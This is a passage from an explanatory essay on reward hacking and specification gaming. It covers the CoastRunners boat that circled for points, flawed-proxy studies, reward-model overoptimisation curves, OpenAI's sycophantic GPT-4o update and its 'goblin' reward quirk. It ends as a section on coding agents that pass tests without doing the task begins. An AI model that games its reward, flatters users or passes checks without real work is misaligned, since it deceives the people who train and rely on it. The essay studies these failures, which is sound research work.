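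A generator does not always learn to stay within such a limit. In *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design*, over 40% of the generated molecules were in the region where all the models were reliable, but training did not always raise this share. The study suggests that the pass-or-fail form of the limit may be the cause, since a molecule just outside the region scores no better than one far away. Thompson had the same difficulty with his circuits when small improvements did not change their score.

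A model that is accurate on average can still have this problem. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a model can predict almost all the variation in true values and still give its highest score to the worst candidate. A check of random candidates can easily miss a rare error that a search through many candidates will find, as in Wahi's toy model.

They therefore recommend checking only what the model selects. In each round, they draw a batch of candidates and measure the one the model ranks highest. They tested this on neural network design tasks with known answers. After 120 rounds, the results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how well the model guided a search. For the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33 in one setting.

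Ma and Zhao also point to a disputed case in materials science. A model screened millions of possible crystals for stability, and an automated laboratory that used its rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers concluded that most of these were misidentified or already known. The case shows that a laboratory result can itself be a weak test, but not that the search exploited the stability model, because misidentification is a fault in checking the products.

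Protein design is the clearest success for gradient ascent against a trained network. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. BindCraft holds AlphaFold's weights fixed and changes a sequence until AlphaFold confidently predicts that the protein will bind to a chosen target. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) reports that BindCraft's average laboratory success rate was 49.5% across ten targets. *TorchCraft* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the newer AlphaFold 3. Each of its eight design campaigns, which covered two kinds of protein, produced at least one protein that bound to its target in the laboratory.

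These systems supplement AlphaFold's confidence with other safeguards. BindCraft has a second network revise the parts of the sequence away from the binding site, then checks the result with AlphaFold again. Liu and colleagues add a term to the objective that keeps the mix of amino acids close to a realistic one, because a good predicted structure doesn't guarantee that cells will produce the protein. For one target, cells produced more of the designed proteins in the round that used this term than in the previous round. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading a model's scores as laboratory success rates. Checking designs with another model can't fully replace laboratory tests, since *ProtDBench* (2026) found that structure predictors agree only to a limited extent on which designs will bind.

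Protein designers can also tolerate many failures. Liu and colleagues generated 3,000 designs for each target in the first four campaigns and filtered them before choosing which to test. A design that exploits an error in AlphaFold wastes one laboratory test, and the project succeeds if a few other designs work.

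## Reinforcement learning, and the boat that circled instead of racing

BindCraft can follow a gradient because its score comes from a network. A video game only gives points, and nobody can calculate how they would change if a player steered slightly further left, so a program has to learn by trial and error. This is called reinforcement learning. In 2016, a program trained this way on a boat-racing game learned to steer its boat in circles.

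### How rewarded actions become more likely

The learning system is called an agent. At each step it observes the state of its environment, such as the positions of the boats. It then chooses an action, such as steering left, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with less weight on later ones:

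return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

A policy-gradient method lets the agent play and then adjusts every weight in its network:

change in weight = step size × return × slope of the log-probability of the chosen action

The slope depends only on the network's own output, so backpropagation can compute it without knowing how the game works.

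Suppose a boat reaches a fork where it can enter a lagoon or continue along the course. A single weight w sets the probability of entering the lagoon at 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50% when w = 0. The slope is then +0.5 if the boat enters the lagoon and −0.5 if it continues. Let the step size be 0.1 and the return be 10 for the lagoon and 4 for the course. A run through the lagoon raises w by 0.5, and a run along the course lowers it by 0.2. Either run makes the boat more likely to repeat its choice, but the lagoon run has the larger effect.

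Engineers usually subtract the average return first, here 7, which makes learning less noisy. This leaves 3 for the lagoon and −3 for the course, so w rises by 0.15 after either run, and the probability of entering the lagoon goes from 50% to 54%. The formula contains nothing about racing, and it has no effect on actions the agent never tries.

### The boat in CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

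The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

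Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies besides designing rewards more carefully. The agent could imitate people, since nearly all of them would try to finish the race. People could also rate its runs, and a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, which would probably favour finishing.

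They warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong. An agent trained on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters, even in a setting where the stakes are higher. If a neural network inferred the reward, adversarial examples could create regions of high reward that don't match any sensible goal.

### Why circling beats finishing

An example with invented numbers shows how large a finishing bonus would have to be to make racing the better choice. Suppose each target is worth 100 points, and the course has 30 targets and takes 120 seconds, so racing earns 3,000 points. A lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets, so circling earns 3,600 points in a 120-second game. The finishing bonus would therefore have to exceed 600 points. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per second, the bonus would have to exceed about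 1,170 points, because a reward received after 120 seconds is worth only about 30% of its full value to the agent.

A longer game creates another problem. Suppose the game lasts up to 300 seconds and ends early if the boat finishes. Without discounting, the options are:

| Plan | Points without a bonus | Points with a bonus of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle throughout | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Circle for 180 seconds, then race | 8,400 | 9,400 |
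| Race at once | 3,000 | 4,000 |

With the bonus, the boat finishes, but only after three minutes in the lagoon. A larger fixed bonus doesn't help, because the boat collects it whether it finishes early or late. Racing immediately is the best strategy only if the bonus shrinks by more than 30 points for every second of delay and a boat that finishes in 120 seconds gets more than 6,000. The agent also has to reach the finish by chance during training before it can learn anything from the bonus.

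*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the reward for hitting targets in the boat race as a shaping reward, which is a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, however, the targets were part of the game's own scoring. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward gives every state a value, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent when that value rises and penalises it when the value falls. Without discounting, a boat that returns to the same spot gets a total of zero from this reward.

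Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind maintain a public list of specification gaming examples, which grew from about 30 in April 2018 to about 60 two years later. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more recent collection, distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, which is similar to the distinction between types of failure in evolutionary search.

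### Nine flawed rewards

Like the stories from evolutionary search, these lists don't show how often rewards fail or what makes failure more likely. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this by training agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments and scoring them on a "true reward" that represented the intended goal. They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights, use the wrong concept, or measure the right thing over too narrow a scope.

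| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid-19 policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No |
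| Covid-19 policy | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of game score | Concept | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and wrong concepts in three of four. These numbers are too small to show which is worse, and they depend on how one measures capability. In Riverraid, for example, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did after an initial improvement.

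The clearest sudden shift occurred in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The agent controlled some of the cars, and its reward was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays put and the others drive at 30, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

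Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments, even when the agents exploited the proxy, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have found little wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three main detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

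Some of these failures are open to dispute. In the Covid-19 simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure only because the true reward included the political damage of acting before the public saw a threat. In insulin dosing, larger networks reduced patients' health risk but cost more, and the true reward was based on cost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed these roles, making health the true reward and cost the proxy.

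### How often true reward eventually falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for over-optimisation in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 squares. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, used the first as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell.

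This figure includes falls of any size, and random rewards differ from those people design, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects fail. In the experiments, falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller for short-sighted agents, which discount future rewards heavily. The number of states made no clear difference.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards measures how wrong the proxy is.

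Suppose a walker in a walled field wants to go north (the true reward) but follows a compass (the proxy) that points 60° too far east. Walking 1 km in the compass direction takes her 0.5 km north. She then meets a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Each kilometre she follows it south-east still gains her 0.26 km in the compass direction, but takes her 0.71 km back south. If the compass were only 30° off, she would follow the wall north-west instead and keep moving north. The proxy and the true reward can therefore rise together until the search reaches a limit on what is possible, after which the true reward can fall while the proxy keeps rising. A search may meet many such limits, and the proxy rises more slowly after each one, which makes a fall in true reward more likely.

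This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. A move at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. In the worst case the true direction is θ further away, so the move could lower true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when

cos φ < sin θ

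With θ = 60°, the limit is 0.87. The walker continues while the rate is 1 and stops at the wall, where the rate drops to 0.26. With θ = 30°, the limit is 0.5, so she still stops at the wall, although following it would have taken her further north. She doesn't know which way the compass is wrong, and if her true destination lay 60° east of north, walking north-west would take her away from it.

In the experiments this rule prevented every fall, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smallest in randomly generated environments, where the median was close to zero. The rule needs a reliable upper limit on θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the designers underestimate the angle.

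### Training against the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy produces. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined what it means for a proxy to be unhackable, but essentially only the true reward met their definition.

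Their remedy subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy, based on the χ² divergence. This divergence is the ratio of how often the new policy visits each combination of state and action to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The usual KL penalty for language models compares only the choice of actions. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time can therefore receive a small KL penalty while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

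The table shows the true reward in four environments. Higher is better, and the first and third rows are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

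The penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin dosing tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which nobody can measure in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them. They prove that this amounts to maximising

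r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. To reach a given P, a policy must change its visits by at least χ² = P², so the penalty applies only to changes beyond that minimum. If r is 0.8, a cautious policy with P = 1 and χ² = 1.5 scores 0.38. A more extreme one with P = 3 and χ² = 26 scores −0.07, so training favours the cautious one. The score is also a guaranteed minimum improvement in true reward, if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the policy avoids situations that the reference policy never visits.

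In five environments, the method had better worst-case results than the earlier penalty and was competitive on true reward. The better worst-case results are unsurprising, since the method optimises the worst case. Part of the advantage came from estimating the visits more accurately, which also improved the earlier method. The evaluation left out runs that entered situations the reference policy never reaches, where a proxy is least reliable. Liu and colleagues also have no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

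### Whether the failures depend on careless rewards and toy worlds

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, and a careful designer might have avoided many of the failures. Pan and colleagues deliberately used flawed proxies, and four of the nine proxies still did no harm when networks grew. In CoastRunners, anyone who watched the boat could see the problem. None of these studies measures how often rewards fail when competent engineers write them for real use.

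The CoastRunners experiment used the game's own score as the reward, which looked reasonable to the people who chose it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as "a practical daily issue" for people who train reinforcement learning agents. Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators, because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the environment. For example, the designer of a real traffic system might assume that its routing software has no security holes, and a capable agent could find one.

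Toy examples would be less worrying if more capable agents stopped exploiting their rewards. Pan and colleagues found the opposite in most of their failures. Recent work with language models gives mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on the small puzzles from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which have a second score that the agent can't see. Neither reinforcement learning nor using models of up to 14 billion parameters corrected the reward hacking. In a coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking appeared only above a certain model size.

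*SpecBench* (2026) found the reverse trend. It compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the evidence from two studies of reward hacking in language models as consistent but weak, partly because one of the studies used an artificial series of training tasks.

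These results can be compatible. A more capable agent can more easily find an exploit, but it can also more easily do the task properly, so the outcome probably depends on which scores higher. In SpecBench, both strong and weak models got nearly full marks on the visible tests, so an exploit could add little to the score of a model that could write a correct program. In CoastRunners, circling scored higher than any normal race, so a more capable agent trained on the same score would probably have circled too.

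## Learned reward models, and quality that rises and then falls

CoastRunners displayed a score, but a helpful answer or a good summary has none, so companies that build chatbots train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI found that as optimisation against a reward model got stronger, the quality of the answers rose, levelled off and then fell, following a predictable curve.

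### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

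P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the contractor's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

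This loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The labels are also noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of pairs.

### The training objective

The policy starts as a language model that has learned to imitate answers written by people. Call this starting policy π₀ and the policy in training π. For each prompt x, the policy writes an answer y, and training maximises the average of

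r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The first term favours answers with high scores, and the second is the KL penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a larger β penalises moving away from that policy more heavily. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

For most of their models, they added a third term, γ × ln π(z), averaged over text z from the language model's original training data. This term rewards the policy for still predicting that text well. They added it because RLHF had lowered the policy's scores on public language tests.

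Without the third term, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r/β). Suppose two answers are equally likely under π₀ and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β = 0.5, the odds in its favour become e², or about 7.4 to 1. With β = 0.1, they become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore lets a small but consistent difference in reward largely determine the policy's behaviour.

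The method improved the models. People preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to answers from GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time.

### A large model in place of human judges

To find out when such training goes too far, researchers would need human ratings at many stages, which would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

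They set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gold scores:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the improvement wears off (this β is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). Each method has its own α and β.

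For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats. By the formula for best-of-n, this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers:

| Answers compared | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
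| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The decline after the peak is slow, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. It implies infinitely fast improvement at the start, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives fitted worse. Its peak is at ln d = α/β − 1, so α = 1 and β = 0.4 would put the peak at a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

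### Why quality falls

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, because with such noise alone the gold score would keep rising, as in the earlier example of the optimiser's curse. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that noise mainly lowers α. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

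Length is a plausible example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher even where the extra text adds nothing. OpenAI's researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people wanted short ones. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cites evidence that answers grow longer throughout RLHF and that length accounts for a large part of the measured gains.

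The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and scores for a single prompt can be less regular. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 gave "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 gave a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

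The gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the gap between two reward models. Real training has a further gap, between what contractors choose and what people want. The gold and proxy models also shared the same GPT-3 design, so they may make some of the same errors, which the experiment could not detect.

### What moved the peak

As reward models grew larger, β fell smoothly for both methods, so quality peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every size.

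More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

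Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the optimisation pressure of different methods.

The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but it did not improve the gold score. Its effect on quality was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty can fail altogether, for reasons given in a later section.

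Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current answers. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, splitting the training into k such rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round helps less. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that repeated rounds also gave diminishing gains in later experiments.

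### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with spread σ. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of K and M comparisons to learn from can improve average quality by at most

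σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If p = 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow for 7.6 nats of useful optimisation and a million allow for 14.5. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the highest possible gain by only 38%. The formula is a limit on the best use of the data, so it explains why gains run out but not why quality falls.

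Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, for n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the square root of ln M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model, the square root accounted for 99.2%, ln M for 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M for only 57%. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root in particular.

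Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but quality can still fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain.

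### Whether quality has to fall

Whether true quality eventually declines depends on where the reward model's errors lie, so Wang, Tian and colleagues go too far in calling the decline a "structural guarantee". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four patterns for best-of-n, in which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then recovers, or falls from the start.

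One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for its highest-scoring answers, among which a higher proxy score meant lower quality. When the faulty region covers the top 5% of answers, best-of-5 returns an answer from it 23% of the time, and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. Quality therefore rose at first and then fell as the number of sampled answers increased.

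The proposed remedy is to choose among the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Setting λ to zero ignores the score, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. When the faulty region was 5%, the best value of λ raised average quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. Finding that value requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which may be expensive to collect. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best choice was not to optimise.

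Khalaf and colleagues also state that quality changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward. This can't be true in general. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and 0 otherwise. A single draw is worth 0.49 on average, best-of-10 is worth 0.90, best-of-1,000 is worth 0.01 and best-of-a-million is worth almost 1. The claim does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, quality may rise again after falling, although generating enough answers to find out could be too expensive.

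### Errors that help

Errors in the reward affect reinforcement learning differently, because it changes the policy gradually. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some wrong rewards do no harm and others speed up learning.

In their simplest model, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward is above or below the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62. The push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer soon takes nearly all the probability. The average is then close to 0.8. Learning almost stops because the best answer has a tiny probability and its reward is only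 0.2 above the average.

Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 as well. Only the best answer is above average, so training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They classify errors as follows:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Reward hacking |
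| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Slower learning |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | Little or none |
| A very improbable answer gets a wrong score | Little or none |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Faster learning |

The reward model's errors on improbable answers are harmless only when training is limited. In the proof, the probability below which errors are harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. Best-of-n lacks this protection, because with enough samples it will find a rare answer that the reward model overrates.

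The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one. Shang and colleagues changed the test to ignore mistakes in which every rejected answer scored below the policy's average. When they trained four language models with 13 reward models each, the changed test was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve the policy most. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither test is a reliable way to choose a reward model.

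They also tested partial credit on a language model that had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its answer with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. Thompson's circuits needed credit for small improvements because none of the early ones could do the task, whereas this language model already followed both instructions occasionally. Still, in some of the uneven cases, partial credit worked and rewarding only fully correct answers failed.

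### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considered this a safety concern, partly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

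OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, so the signal is informative, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and to the training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In the shorter account, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

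The usual tests before release looked good, and most users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the positive results. The trial was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it used in training.

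The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

This resembles the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but OpenAI published no measurements of quality during training. Its explanation concerns the balance between signals more than the amount of optimisation. If the signals were weighted badly, even mild optimisation could have produced a more flattering model.

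### The models that mentioned goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced an odder habit, its models' use of goblins and gremlins as metaphors, to a single reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase seemed harmless, and the company did not find the cause until the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

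ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style, which was meant to encourage playful language, gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets. Nobody had intended it to favour creature metaphors.

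The company applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. One likely reason is that all of the model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so training in one setting can affect others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the words more often, some of the model's answers became examples to imitate in later training, and the next model used the words even more. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and investigators found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

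The score comparison is strong evidence that the reward favoured these words. The evidence for how they spread is less direct, because OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward to see whether the habit disappeared. But GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, which fits the explanation that the habit spread through the training data.

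OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so engineers gave it a written instruction in Codex, the company's coding tool. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

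## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Nobody can write a program that measures playfulness, so OpenAI's reward for a nerdy style relied on a model's judgement. In code and mathematics, however, a program can check much of the result directly, and AI companies now train their models heavily on such checks. The models have become better programmers, but some have also learned to pass the checks without doing the task.

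### Rewards from tests and answer checkers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier that follows fixed rules. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it runs a test suite, which is a list of inputs with the outputs they should produce. The reward is usually 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

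The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely, as it did for the boat at the fork. Models trained this way typically write out long reasoning before they answer, so people call them reasoning models.

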